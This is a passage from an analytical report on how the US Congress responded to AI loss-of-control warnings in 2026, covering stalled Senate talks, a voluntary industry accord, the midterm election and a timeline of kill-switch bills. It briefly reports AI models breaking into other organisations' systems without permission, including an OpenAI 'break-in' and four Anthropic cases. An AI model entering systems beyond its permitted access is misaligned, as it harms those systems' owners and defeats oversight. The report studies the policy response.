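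Hawley's interest predated the hearing. He had announced his investigation three weeks earlier, and he and Blumenthal already had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. If Kokotajlo's testimony affects legislation, it will probably affect details such as how long outside investigators may stay.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the bill, so his committee could not vote on it until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

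The bill the senators had been discussing would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But it would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks (preemption). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Democrats who accepted the deal might have given up laws like California's in exchange for powers that only Trump's commerce secretary could use.

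Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. These groups wanted Congress to act on the danger but were sceptical of the bill most likely to pass.

Trump gave the senators less to gain from an agreement, even if they could reach one. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies, which suggested that he would veto a new law. A Republican who voted for the bill might then anger the president without the bill becoming law. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, was one of the few who openly disagreed with the word "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting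 guardrails* (2026). This would be expected if career interests kept others quiet, though one senator is weak evidence of that.

Competition with China was a weaker objection to this bill. Johnson argued that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium, but the three senators were not proposing one. Thune said Congress could guard against the worst threats without harming the country's position in the race. Johnson's argument applied better to Sanders's proposals, but as Speaker he could use it as a reason not to hurry any AI bill through the House.

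Some Republicans also distrusted the people giving the warnings. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes and have some ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Checking the connections of people who give warnings is reasonable, for the same reason as it was with Horizon's fellows in 2023. But suspicion does not explain Cruz's behaviour very well, because he also called the danger "scary stuff" on television and kept negotiating.

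When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Senate Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch the next day. Democrats expected to gain seats, so they had a reason to wait. By 9 October, some of them feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to force through their own bill, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

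Disagreement over the bill's contents was probably the most important of these causes. In July, before Coxon's post, Trump's "hoax" remark and the last-minute rush, Cruz had already given it as the reason for the delay. Trump's opposition then gave both parties less reason to compromise. Ignorance of the risk explains little. Trump and Johnson had heard the warnings and thought them false or exaggerated, so the deficit model's acceptance premise failed for them. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar believed enough of the warnings to start writing a law, but could not agree on its terms.

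### An accord instead of a law

On the day the talks' failure became public, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Johnson, who had proposed a meeting between Congress and the companies, appeared beside Trump and several of the executives, according to Roll Call. The companies promised internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

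The break-in seems to have influenced the accord, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. The accord also includes outside audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 after companies objected. The companies could accept the audits this time because the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements.

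In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the beginning of February 2027. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their recent security incidents. A subpoena is a legal demand, so the companies have less choice about what to reveal than they do in a briefing.

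### The election and plans for 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centres, we cannot tell from the poll how many voters were worried about loss of control and how many about their electricity bills.

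Congress had already responded to the second worry. In the week of Sanders's private briefing, House leaders scheduled a vote on a bill to protect households from energy costs caused by data centres. WYSO describes the vote as an acknowledgement of voters' anxiety about AI. House leaders scheduled no vote on the off-switch or audit bills. Members hear about electricity prices from constituents who can show them what they are being charged, and can help those constituents without having to believe a forecast about AI.

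Senate Democrats disagreed about how to organise their work on AI. In an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a special AI committee and a plan ready for the first day. He complained that Democrats were perceived as having done nothing since their working group began three years earlier. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint House and Senate committee. Schumer won on 1 December without saying where he stood. In the House, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from their own committees. An organisation that briefs Congress may therefore have to keep visiting several committees that each control part of the subject.

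Democrats can issue their own subpoenas once the new Congress meets on 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' plans for investigations. Entries from late November cover Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia's chips in China and the Homeland Security Department's contractors. Loss of control over AI will compete with these topics for attention.

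Even with their larger majority, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end Senate debate on an AI law. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and, if everyone votes, up to 31 House Republicans. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk next year. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch, and so has Trump. These statements are more promising than anything in the Senate talks, though Trump has not backed a law.

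### Telling the causes apart

The dates rule out some causes of what members did and make others more likely.

| What members did | When | What the timing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar worked on a bill about AI risks | From the previous Congress | Neither the break-in nor Coxon started it |
| Warner proposed government testing | Before 21 July | The break-in did not cause it |
| Lieu and others introduced the Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The break-in probably decided the date |
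| Lieu and a colleague discussed a special AI committee with the House Democratic leader | Around the start of September | Coxon did not cause it |
| Khanna and Luna called for a new agency and a special session | 9 September | Coxon's post probably decided the date |
| Kennedy sought a vote on his off-switch bill | 16 September | Sanders's briefing did not prompt it |

The break-in appears most often in official documents. Hawley and Blumenthal asked OpenAI about it, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded records of such incidents. The sponsors of another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cited it as their reason for acting. Coxon's post affected what members said more quickly, but its timing helped. METR had published its investigation of the break-in two weeks before, and Congress was about to return from its summer recess. If he had resigned in June, he might have attracted no more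 attention than Kokotajlo did.

Incidents and briefings also overlap. Members learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it, and they learned the details from investigators such as Cotra and witnesses such as Painter. This information was more persuasive than the warnings of 2023, probably because it described something that had happened and the company responsible admitted it.

The earlier briefings may have had a delayed effect on what members proposed. In July 2023 Russell told a Senate subcommittee that any AI system that broke into other computers should trigger a kill switch. Three years later a system did so, and two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Lieu introduced a kill switch bill in the House. Nothing on the public record connects the bill to Russell's testimony, and a kill switch is an obvious enough idea that it could have arisen independently.
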